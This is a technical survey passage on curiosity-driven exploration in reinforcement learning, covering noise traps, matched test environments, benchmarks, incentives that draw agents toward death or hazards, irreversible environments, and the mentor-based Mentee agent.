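The task score is a poor way to judge any choice of bonus and weight. An agent can score well because the noise happens to accompany success, as in Bowling, or badly just because the task is hard. A more direct test is to train the same agent in copies of one environment that differ only in their noise, then compare what it does and what it learns.

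### Build matched environments

A workable procedure is:

1. Build a clean version of the environment and a version with noise that is always present in one place, such as a wall of changing pixels.
2. Build a version in which noise appears only when the agent takes a certain action. Add a new action for this, so that the agent doesn't lose a useful one.
3. Build a control version in which the new action costs the agent just as much time but always shows the same image.
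4. Train the agent in every version with the same settings, first without any task reward. Run an agent that acts at random in every version too.
5. Repeat everything with several random seeds and several layouts.
6. Record the bonus at the noise and elsewhere, the state coverage, the share of time spent at the noise, and the dynamics model's error on a fixed set of transitions.

Agents need to be tested with both noise they can't affect and noise they can trigger, because some pass only one test. Inverse-dynamics features, for example, tend to drop the first kind but keep the second. If the real environment has slippery floors or unreliable motors, the designer should also add a test where actions sometimes have random results, since a bonus that doesn't reward random pixels can still reward random movement.

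The control version separates the agent's attraction to noise from the time it loses to noise. In Mazzaglia and colleagues' Mountain Car test, the frozen car made the two hard to tell apart.

A curiosity reward that works well in one layout can do badly in another, so testing an agent in only one layout can mislead a designer. *Merits of curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea, 2024) compared six intrinsic rewards in many small generated worlds of about 100 states. Agents rewarded for novelty were among the best at finding every state and at modelling the world when most of the states formed a straight line, but among the worst at both when the same number of states formed a branching tree.

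### Four measures

The coin tile and the corridor show why coverage alone is not enough to test whether an agent learns. Over 100 steps, the prediction-error agent walks the corridor twice and spends the other 98 steps on the tile. It visits both places, so its coverage is 100%, but its bonus stays at 0.25 and its squared error in the corridor is still 0.25. An agent choosing between the two places at random would walk the corridor about 50 times and reduce that error to almost zero.

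Gruaz and colleagues found the same thing in a larger world, which included rooms where an action could move the agent to a random neighbouring state. Agents rewarded for surprise were among the best at finding every state and learning the probability of each transition, but once they had learned enough, they spent most of their time in the random room. Coverage doesn't measure this because it counts only first visits, so it never falls when an agent stays at the noise afterwards.

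An agent can also spend time at the noise without being drawn to it. Agents rewarded for information gain drifted towards random behaviour as their bonus ran out, and they still visited the random room only because they had no reason to be anywhere else. Comparison with an agent that acts at random helps to identify such cases. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) used this baseline for an observer that divided its attention between animate and randomly moving objects. It diagnosed "white noise fixation" when the observer's ratio of attention to animate over inanimate objects was more than two standard deviations below that of a random policy. In its tests, an agent rewarded for disagreement among its models got high rewards from the noise, because the models never settled on the same average prediction.

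The bonus should fade at the noise, but a bonus that was always zero would pass that test, so the designer also has to check that the model has learned what it can. The fixed set of transitions used for this check should come from the whole environment, not from the agent's own experience. Otherwise, an agent that stays in one room will score well by knowing only that room. Where outcomes are random, the model's predictions should be close to the true average or the true probabilities, and its error on single outcomes is a poor measure of what it has learned.

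### A benchmark of seven methods

Hou and colleagues ran matched tests of their own method, Learning Progress Monitoring, against six other methods. They began with the pairs of handwritten digits that Mavor-Parker and colleagues had used. Over five runs, the bonus from Learning Progress Monitoring fell to zero for both the predictable and the random pairs after about 150 training steps. Aleatoric mapping took about 400 steps, and before that its bonuses for the two kinds of pairs differed, so an agent would have preferred the random pairs for a while. ETD, the bonus for distance in time, stayed higher for the random pairs.

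This result is encouraging about noise, but it doesn't show whether Learning Progress Monitoring would guide an agent towards the predictable pairs. Its bonuses for the predictable and random pairs were similar from the start, so an agent would have little reason to prefer either. Some early reward for the random pairs is justified, because the model can learn what an average digit from 2 to 9 looks like.

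Hou and colleagues next tested agents in a three-room maze built in the MiniWorld simulator, with 2,176 states to visit and colour images of 160 by 120 pixels. In one noisy version, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In another, choosing to do nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The agents had no task reward. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs over ten runs, more than agents using any other method.

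The paper reports the clean maze results inconsistently. In the text, Learning Progress Monitoring has the highest coverage "across all environments", at an average of 1,347.6 states, but in a figure caption ETD is the best in the clean maze, with 1,276.1. The numbers agree if 1,347.6 is the average over the three versions of the maze. Learning Progress Monitoring would then have visited about 1,269 states in the clean maze, seven fewer than ETD, and been best on average but not in every maze. It would also have visited 13% more states with the noisy wall than without it. Noise has no obvious way of helping an agent explore, so some of that difference may be chance, and small gaps between methods could be too.

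Hou and colleagues' version of Mountain Car also had an action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table again gives the percentage of 100 regions that each agent visited, over five runs. The EME bonus rewards moves between states that a learned distance measure places far apart.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 | 12.4% |
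| Disagreement (an ensemble) | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 | 33.1% |
| ETD | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 | 85.9% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage when noise was added, partly because it covered less to begin with. Without noise, it covered only 77% of the regions, while disagreement covered 91%. Measuring the relative fall favors agents that explore little, since one that covered 10% of the regions both with and without noise would show no fall at all. Designers should therefore look at the coverage itself as well as the fall.

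With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring leads disagreement by 6 points. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference over five runs is about 7 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Confirming a 6-point gap at two standard errors would take about 27 runs of each method. Inverse-dynamics features fall from 91% to 13%, a drop far too large to be due to chance, and they also collapsed in the earlier Mountain Car test.

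Aleatoric mapping covered only a third of the regions even without noise, so something other than noise was limiting it. One possible cause is λ, the penalty on high variance estimates, which strongly affects this method. The paper doesn't list the value it used.

In the Atari tests, agents received the game's points as well as a curiosity bonus. Hou and colleagues gave each game two extra idle actions, and in the noisy version these replaced the screen with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring came first in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise. Points give an agent a reason to leave the photographs, so these tests measure how well the points and bonus work together under noise, not just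 the bonus.

A run on Montezuma's Revenge without added noise shows what a healthy bonus can look like. The bonus faded as the agent became familiar with its surroundings, then jumped after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered an area it had never seen. A late rise in the bonus is a good sign if coverage rises too. If the agent instead spends more time at the noise source, it has probably found a new trap.

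Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a comparison by another group would be valuable. The tests also used artificial noise. A model can learn nothing from random pixels and unrelated photographs beyond their averages, but traffic, leaves and other people are partly predictable. A model could keep improving its predictions of them for a long time, and a reward for progress would then keep the agent watching something learnable but useless, which none of these tests would detect.

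### When more variety means less knowledge

Counting visited states measures learning only if seeing more means learning more. That isn't true of the alarm machine described by Viteri and colleagues, where the agent must choose permanently between inspection and play. The machine has one button for inspection and two for play, and every observation is one of two digits in one of two colours. In inspection mode, the first press reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. After the first press in either mode, the machine alternates between showing its display and reporting whether the alarm is ringing now. The display never changes in inspection mode, while in play mode the agent's button sets the digit and a coin flip sets the colour.

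Any score for variety ranks an agent in inspection mode below one in play mode, although the agent in inspection mode has learned something the other hasn't. The agent in play mode can see all four observations over and over, while the agent in inspection mode sees the same one almost every time.

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether the history collected under one can stand in for the history another would have collected. Suppose someone holds a record of everything agent A did and saw, and tries to produce a fake record for agent B. They may use random numbers, and they know both policies, but they don't know which of the possible worlds is the real one. The error is

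error = the smallest achievable value of [largest gap between fake and real records in any possible world]

where the gap is the largest difference in the probability that the fake and real records give to any event. Policy A explores at least as well as B if, for every length of B's record, a long enough record from A brings this error as close to zero as desired. A explores strictly better if the reverse fails.

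You can fake a record from play mode if you have one from inspection mode. The inspection record contains the alarm reports, and you can add the display by choosing digits as B would and flipping coins for the colours. But you can't reliably fake an inspection record from a play record. Suppose the alarm has been silent for a thousand reports. The play record looks the same whether the alarm will never ring or will ring later, but inspection would have given opposite answers in those two worlds, so any fake is wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is exactly (1 − s)/2, however long it watches.

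This standard is strict because it depends on the worst possible world, however unlikely. Viteri and colleagues use a prior that gives a one-half probability that the alarm never rings and makes each possible delay half as likely as the one before. Under that prior, the chance of a later ring after 20 silent reports is about one in a million, so an agent that skipped inspection has lost little except time. The worst case matters more to a designer who doesn't trust the prior, or who needs the answer before the alarm rings.

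### Three rewards that choose the display

Rewards for rare observations and for surprise favour play, as noted earlier, and Viteri and colleagues proved the same for empowerment.

The bonus for rare observations was 1/√(n + 1), where n is how often the agent has already seen the observation. Seeing one observation n times gives a total of about 2√n, but spreading n sightings evenly over two observations gives about 2.8√n, so the bonus is larger for variety. After 64 steps, an agent that inspected has received at most 18, while an agent that keeps pressing the same play button has received more than 18.2, and the gap keeps widening. With no limit on the number of steps, every policy's total is infinite, so the bonus cannot rank the policies.

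The proof for surprise compares the modes step by step. The first press is equally surprising in both. Each later look at the display gives the playing agent one bit of surprise, from the colour, and gives the inspecting agent none. The alarm reports are, on average, at least as surprising to the playing agent as to the inspecting agent. Inspecting therefore never yields more surprise on average than playing at any step, so changing the discount factor can't make it score higher.

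Empowerment is how much influence the agent's actions have on what it will observe. In play mode the agent's button determines the digit, which gives the agent one bit of influence each time it looks at the display, while in inspection mode it has none. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore keeps the display responsive and never checks the alarm. In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, agents rewarded for empowerment explored poorly for a different reason. They expected little control in unfamiliar places, so they stayed where they were.

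Rewarding an agent for visiting states evenly doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate three-state world, Viteri and colleagues found that every optimal policy under such a reward went to a random state that revealed nothing and stayed there.

### When rewards for information succeed

Viteri and colleagues tested four rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs, including information gain. With any discount factor below 1, all four lead the agent to choose inspection. They give different results in a second example, where the agent doesn't know four bits and all sixteen combinations are equally likely. One first action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and makes the fourth impossible to learn. The table gives the total reward without discounting.

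| Reward for each change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared changes in the square roots of probabilities | 1.50 | 1.76 |

With either of the last two rewards, the agent chooses the three bits, and it still does at any discount factor of 0.9 or more. The absolute changes in a single update add up to at most 2, so one large discovery earns less reward than a series of small ones. Information gain has no such limit, and its expected total depends only on how much the agent knows at the end.

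Information gain can also fail, depending on how the agent totals it. Without discounting, every policy on the alarm machine has an expected total of two bits, the entropy of the prior, because watching the alarm forever reduces the expected uncertainty to zero. Inspection and play therefore tie, even though a playing agent's record can never replace the answer from inspection. Discounting breaks the tie in favour of inspection because it rewards learning sooner.

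But discounting can also make an agent choose to learn less. Suppose one choice reveals one bit now and nothing afterwards, while another reveals both that bit and a second one after ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first choice is worth 1 bit and the second is worth 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 bits, so the agent picks the first.

Both problems disappear when there is a finite list of possible worlds, each with a positive prior probability, and no discounting. Under these conditions, Viteri and colleagues' guarantee holds for information gain and for squared changes in probability. The finite list matters because if the least likely world has probability a, and the average error over all worlds is ε, the error in any one world is at most ε/a. With infinitely many worlds there is no smallest probability, so the average error can vanish while some world still has an error of one half. The guarantee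 extends to some infinite sets of worlds, but not to the alarm machine. It also doesn't cover neural networks that only approximate their beliefs.

Viteri and colleagues also built a score directly from the errors in faking other policies' records. It rises with every strict improvement in exploration, for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can compute it in general. They tried simplified versions on 22 small sets of worlds, choosing policies for three steps and testing them against everything a four-step policy could have observed. Policies chosen to minimise the average error did better than those rewarded for squared changes in belief in 18 sets, and worse in two. But they did worse in 15 of the 22 than policies that minimised the worst error while earning at least as much of the belief reward. An earlier test with fewer targets had found no wins.

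A designer can use the idea without computing the score. After training, the designer can run several other policies in the simulator, including ones that make a different first choice, and measure how well the curious agent's model predicts what they observe. These runs should begin at the original starting point, because a permanent choice may have put part of the environment out of the agent's reach. On the alarm machine, a model trained in play mode would predict the display's odds perfectly, and the designer would see the gap only by testing its predictions of what inspection would have shown.

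## Check whether curiosity draws the agent to danger

An agent can pass every test in the previous section and still destroy itself, because driving off a staircase increases its state coverage and improves its dynamics model. Designers therefore have to test directly for damage and death.

### Why danger pays

Suppose a robot can learn the same unknown fact by pulling either of two levers, but one lever also knocks over a vase. A reward for information gain contains no term for harm, so breaking the vase doesn't lower the reward. It may even raise it, because the robot also learns how vases break. Damage to the robot itself lowers the reward only if it reduces what the robot can learn later. The information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues therefore avoids traps it could never leave, but this incentive doesn't protect the vase.

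Novelty bonuses can favour danger because an agent has rarely been in places that usually kill it. Suppose an agent spends 100 steps of every episode in a safe corridor, and in one episode out of 100 it survives long enough to spend one step between two laser gates. After 10,000 episodes it has spent a million steps in the corridor and 100 between the gates. If the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of steps already spent in a place, another step in the corridor earns 0.001 and another step between the gates earns 0.1.

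Outcomes near a hazard also tend to be hard to predict, because a slightly mistimed jump can end very differently from a well-timed one. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* plots the bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge. Eight of the labelled spikes came when the player narrowly escaped an enemy and four when it lost a life, compared with two when it picked something up.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* also reports that once the agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game. They tentatively suggest that this happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. They did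 not test this explanation, and other things may have contributed. For example, the agent normalised its bonus, which can keep a small remaining reward from fading.

### What death costs the agent

An agent's willingness to take risks depends partly on whether its return stops when the game ends. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can stay in a room where its future bonuses are worth 2, or try a jump that has a 50% chance of reaching new rooms where they are worth 3. If it misses, it dies and needs 50 steps to get back to the first room through the familiar start of the game, which yields no bonus.

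| Return after death | Staying | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 2 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Continues into the next game | 2 | 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰ × 2 ≈ 2.1 |

The agent jumps only if the return continues after death. In that case, Burda and colleagues write, death is just another transition, and the agent avoids it only if dying is boring. They removed the end-of-game signal because it can reveal the task. For example, in the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score.

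When the agent that played with the skull died, its intrinsic return continued but its task return ended. Once it expected no more task reward, the only drawback of dying was therefore having to walk back.

*CrafterDojo* (2025) reports a related effect in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft with 22 achievements to unlock. Without a penalty for death, the trained agent ended its episodes early once it could not unlock anything more. With a penalty, it survived longer, which gave it time to find diamonds and wait for crops to ripen.

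If the return stops at death, the agent may look careful only because death is worth zero and staying alive is worth more as long as the bonuses are positive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an idealised agent that knows how its environment works avoids any action leading to certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks such actions out if they are always negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore make an agent that avoids death seek it instead.

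Several of the bonuses described earlier can be negative. An aleatoric mapping agent with a weight of 2 on the variance estimate earns −0.25 per step on the coin tile. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever gives a return of −25, so if the agent has no better place to go and its return stops at death, it maximizes its return by dying. Conditional Information Gain can be negative in familiar places, so it could create the same incentive if death cut a plan short.

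*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, includes a simple test for this kind of bias. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early. Each step earns a reward of 1 in one version and −1 in the other. To test a curious agent, a designer could add a harmless exit to an environment the agent already knows well. If the agent starts using the exit when its curiosity bonus runs low, it may also end episodes through a fatal fall.

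It also helps to check that the code handles episode endings as intended. OpenAI once accidentally zeroed an array, which made the task return continue past the end of the game. The team noticed only because the value estimate looked suspiciously periodic.

### Survival skills that depend on restarts

Curious agents sometimes seem to protect themselves. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, and it learned to dodge and kill enemies on its way through more than 30% of the first level. They write that this may be because a player who dies early sees only a small part of the game. Burda and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent playing Breakout avoids dying because losing its last life brings back the full wall of bricks, which it has seen many times and can predict well.

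Such an agent avoids death because dying sends it back to the start of the game, which is dull, so a more interesting start could reverse its behaviour. Crafter, for instance, generates a new map for every episode. If an agent had already explored its current map and its return included bonuses earned after death, dying would be a quick way to get a new map and more bonuses.

The agent also learns these skills by dying, often many times. A robot that breaks beyond repair can't do that, and surviving a risk may make it less careful. Suppose a robot starts out believing there is a 50% chance that a ledge is safe and a 50% chance that each crossing carries a 10% risk of destroying it. After 20 successful crossings, it puts the chance that the ledge is dangerous at only 11%. That update is correct given what the robot has seen, but if the ledge is dangerous, 88% of such robots will be destroyed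 within 20 crossings and can't learn from it.

Martin and colleagues proved a general version of this for idealised agents that learn about their environment. The more risk such an agent survives, the more confident it becomes that its environment is safe, even if it isn't. An agent that never steps on the ledge keeps its original doubt, but curiosity encourages it to take the risks that would reduce that doubt.

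### Lava and ice

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu compared discoveries with deaths in a small grid world. The agent could move forward or turn left or right. Lava ended the episode, and on ice the agent could not control where it ended up. It started in a corner room with an exit between walls and lava. From there it could reach a larger area by a short route across ice or a longer one over firm floor.

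The first agents kept a table of every position and direction, and learned from intrinsic rewards alone. Each completed five runs of 10,000 steps. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often slid into lava. Moving on firm floor had the same result every time, so the agent soon had nothing left to learn there. On ice, as with the unknown bias of the coin tile, there was always a little more to learn about the odds, so the agent kept going back to the ice.

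The agent rewarded for empowerment alone stayed where it started and never died. On firm floor, its three actions led to three different results, so its empowerment was log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Empowerment was lower on ice because chance partly decided the result. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and avoided the ice after learning that it was uncontrollable. This agent made more discoveries per death than the one rewarded for information gain alone.

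However, the ratio of discoveries to deaths can be misleading. An agent that finds 30 states and dies once scores better than one that finds 200 and dies ten times. The ratio is also undefined for any agent that never dies, whether it explores widely or never moves. Designers should report both counts.

The benefit of the sum was less clear when the agents had to learn a dynamics model from images. These agents used DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system built around a world model, and ran for a million steps. Empowerment alone now led the agent to explore its corner room, but the agent still didn't get through the gap. Both rewards were also defined differently. "Information gain" now meant a change in belief about a hidden state, which can keep rewarding noise, and the empowerment formula assumed random actions instead of searching for the most influential ones. The learned model or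 either of the new definitions could have weakened the effect.

### Empowerment as a counterweight

Empowerment discourages death without a separate penalty, because a dead agent can't influence what it observes. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) defines empowerment as the most information an agent's actions could carry to its later observations. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about in a given number of steps. In the paper's block world, an agent that sought empowerment avoided and contained lava, although it received no penalty for dying.

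The number of steps matters. Suppose an agent can move north, south, east or west, a river of lava runs along its east side, and all deaths look the same to the agent.

| Agent's position | Outcomes after one step | Outcomes after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 (2 bits) | 9 (3.17 bits) |
| Beside the lava | 4 (2 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) |
| In the lava | 1 (0 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |

Empowerment measured over one step is as high on the river bank as on open floor, because falling in counts as one more outcome the agent can choose. The agent still loses future reward if it falls, but it has no reason to stay away from the bank unless empowerment is measured over at least two steps. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes the more general point that short-term and long-term empowerment usually lead to different actions.

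Empowerment can also be added to a task reward, as *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) did for a simulated ball that could reach its goal by a short, dangerous path or a longer, safer one. The empowerment reward shifted the agent's preference towards the safer path, away from a tunnel where it had less control.

Calculating empowerment was long practical only in small worlds. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate it by training a policy to carry out as many distinguishable skills as possible from wherever it starts. A second policy then seeks out places that offer many skills. In Crafter, this agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent trained on intrinsic rewards. It learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, and early in training it built shelters.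 An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make complex things. The main measure was achievements, so the results don't show how many deaths the empowerment agent's survival skills prevented.

Ji and colleagues had to limit the agent's control-seeking to the objects it carried, because learning to control its own health would have included learning to lower it. An agent that seeks control can also affect others. In Crafter, the agent gathered resources and changed the landscape, which is harmless in a game but may not be in a shared workshop.

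*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent that seeks empowerment can get stuck with an object that is easy to control and has many states. Such an object is the opposite of a noisy TV, whose images the agent can't control. A dial that the agent can set to any of 1,024 positions in one step gives it 10 bits of empowerment, far more than the 2 bits it gets on open floor.

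An agent can also stay in one place because of how the designer measures empowerment. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) used a grid with a narrow corridor and an open square where a wrong move could trap the agent for a long time. When the researchers measured empowerment using only fixed sequences of actions, it was low in the square, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. Their own method let the agent react to what it observed along the way, and the agent learned to move around the square.

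Data from human players suggest rewarding an agent for variety first and control later. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal. Players who made more progress had visited more varied states and gained more empowerment, a measure of control, but information gain did not correlate with progress. Variety rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. These are correlations from a game with restarts, whereas a robot that can break needs a reward for control from the start, when it knows least about what is dangerous.

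### Log deaths beside coverage

Noise and hazards need separate tests. In the grid with lava and ice, the agent died partly because random ice lay next to lava, so its deaths alone don't show whether it failed to resist noise or would have approached lava anyway. Mantiuk and colleagues also built four simpler kinds of environment that separate the two:

| | Predictable | Random |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | Baseline | Tests resistance to noise |
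| **Harmful** | Tests avoidance of hazards | Tests both together |

DreamerV3 agents trained on intrinsic rewards in these environments and were then tested on new layouts with a task reward. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable environments, while empowerment worked best in random ones. Combining information gain with empowerment usually worked at least as well as using either alone.

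Alongside coverage, a designer should record every death and its cause, as well as near misses. In a simulator, the designer can count near misses by saving the state at regular intervals and trying each available action from it, several times if the results are random. If any action kills the agent, the saved state counts as a near miss. An agent that stays close to a skull without dying will have few deaths but many near misses. Running a random agent in the same environments shows how much of the danger comes from the layout.

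The count should cover all of training, because a curious agent may avoid danger at the end only because it died many times early on. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as requiring every policy during training, including the final one, to be safe.

It also helps to record how much the agent had explored before its first death. An agent that dies on average once every 1,000 steps may still reach nearly the same final coverage over 10,000 steps if it can restart after each death. Without restarts, and with the same risk at every step, it would have a 37% chance of surviving the first 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving all 10,000.

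## Explore where mistakes cannot be undone

Most theory of exploration assumes that the environment is ergodic, which means that an agent can eventually reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. This assumption rules out permanent damage, such as a robot breaking beyond repair. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems don't satisfy it, because they would break before exploring very much. An environment where a vase can be smashed isn't ergodic either, since no action can make the vase whole again.

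Without ergodicity, provably efficient algorithms can fail almost at once. R-MAX, described earlier, assigns high value to actions it hasn't tried often enough, which at worst wastes time if the agent can always come back. Moldovan and Abbeel ran a version of R-MAX in small grid worlds where the agent could drop down a cliff of any height but climb only one level. In one of these worlds, the agent trapped itself on its third move.

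Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes them. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result unless the agent has some knowledge in advance or gets help while it learns.

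### How small risks add up

An agent that can't restart almost certainly won't survive if it keeps exploring at a fixed risk of destruction. If that risk is 1% per exploratory act, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 acts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The agent has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk of each action falls fast enough. If the nth action has a 0.01/n chance of being fatal, the agent has an 87% chance of surviving a million actions, but that chance shrinks toward zero as it continues to act. If the risk is 0.01/n², the agent has a 98% chance of surviving forever. A fading curiosity bonus therefore protects the agent only if its risky actions also become rare quickly enough.

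*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measured what happens when nobody resets the agent. In one test, a simulated robot arm moved objects on a table. As the researchers moved the goals closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. It stayed at zero for agents that were reset after each episode. When the researchers added a shelf that caught falling objects within the arm's reach, no run ended with an object out of reach, although objects left the table just as often. The failures therefore came from irreversibility, not the difficulty of the task. The benchmark doesn't vary the curiosity bonus, so it doesn't show how much worse a curious agent would do.

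### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a common standard for learning agents is dangerous to meet. The standard is asymptotic optimality. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is the average future reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

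best possible value from here − value of the agent's policy from here → 0

in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap averaged over time goes to zero.

The words "from here" make this a lenient standard. An agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could from there. The theorem shows that meeting even this standard dooms the agent.

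It needs one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may sometimes receive the maximum reward, but it cannot receive near-maximal reward forever.

It follows that any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause the event within a set number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either eventually destroyed or left without any real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have many such opportunities. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because opportunities may continue but can't keep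 taking up a steady share of the agent's time.

The proof is short enough to sketch with the staircase:

1. Suppose a strongly optimal robot keeps coming back to the top of a staircase but drives off it only three times in its whole life, surviving each fall.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one exactly until the fourth fall, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could simulate this environment, so the robot has to become optimal there as well.
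3. The robot never takes the fourth fall, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way.
4. In the second environment, driving off the stairs would be worth 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own policy stays below that, so the gap never closes, which contradicts step 2.

The same argument works for any number of falls, so the robot must drive off the stairs infinitely many times. If each fall has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving n falls is at most 0.99ⁿ, which goes to zero.

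### Which agents escape the theorem

The proof assumes that the robot must do well in the second environment, however far-fetched that environment is. Cohen and colleagues write that their results apply to any agent that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. That claim is broader than what they prove, and their own discussion includes an exception. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward, gives every computable environment some probability, but it isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

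The paper illustrates this with a simpler agent of the same kind. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other action's reward switches from 0 to 1 at some unknown time, and the agent starts out 50% sure that the switch will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the switch will never come. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying. If the switch comes at step 200, the agent receives only half of the available reward from then on.

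Another option is to require good performance only in worlds where an action in a given state always has the same effect. The robot then has no reason to repeat a fall. But it may still need to fall once, and that fall could destroy it.

Most agents in this field carry no guarantee of asymptotic optimality. They run for a limited time and their networks only approximate what they should learn, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will be destroyed. It also gives no estimate of how long destruction would take. Its practical value is as a warning that, in a world with fatal mistakes, designers shouldn't aim for an agent that is certain to find the best policy eventually.

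### Let a mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Sometimes it hands control to a mentor, such as a human pilot, and learns from what the mentor does and what happens next.

Mentee keeps probabilities over possible environments and over possible mentor policies. For every number of steps m, it calculates how much information it expects to gain about both from m steps under the mentor's control. Its probability of handing over is

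sum over m and k of [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min(1, η × V/m)

where V is the gain it expected from m steps when it did this calculation k steps ago, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η is a constant. The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so the result is always a valid probability. Including the estimates from recent steps keeps the probability high for long enough that the mentor may stay in control for all m steps.

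With probability 1, the chance that Mentee hands control to the mentor goes to zero, and the value of its policy is in the long run at least as high as the mentor's. The chance of handing over goes to zero because Mentee's initial beliefs have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If the expected information gain stayed high forever, the mentor would keep taking over and Mentee would gain infinite information, which is impossible. Mentee's policy does at least as well as the mentor's because Mentee ends up correctly predicting the results of both policies, and would switch to the mentor's if it were better.

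The second guarantee compares the two policies from Mentee's current state. If Mentee has already fallen into a pit, it only has to match what the mentor would do in the pit. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee's exploration is safe but that Mentee as a whole may not be, because it could still generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

The test of Mentee used a grid of 10 by 10 cells containing reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The other agents had no mentor, so the test is better evidence for having a mentor than for Mentee's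 rule about when to ask for help. Mentee's list of possible mentor policies also suited this mentor well, whereas a human pilot would be much harder to model.

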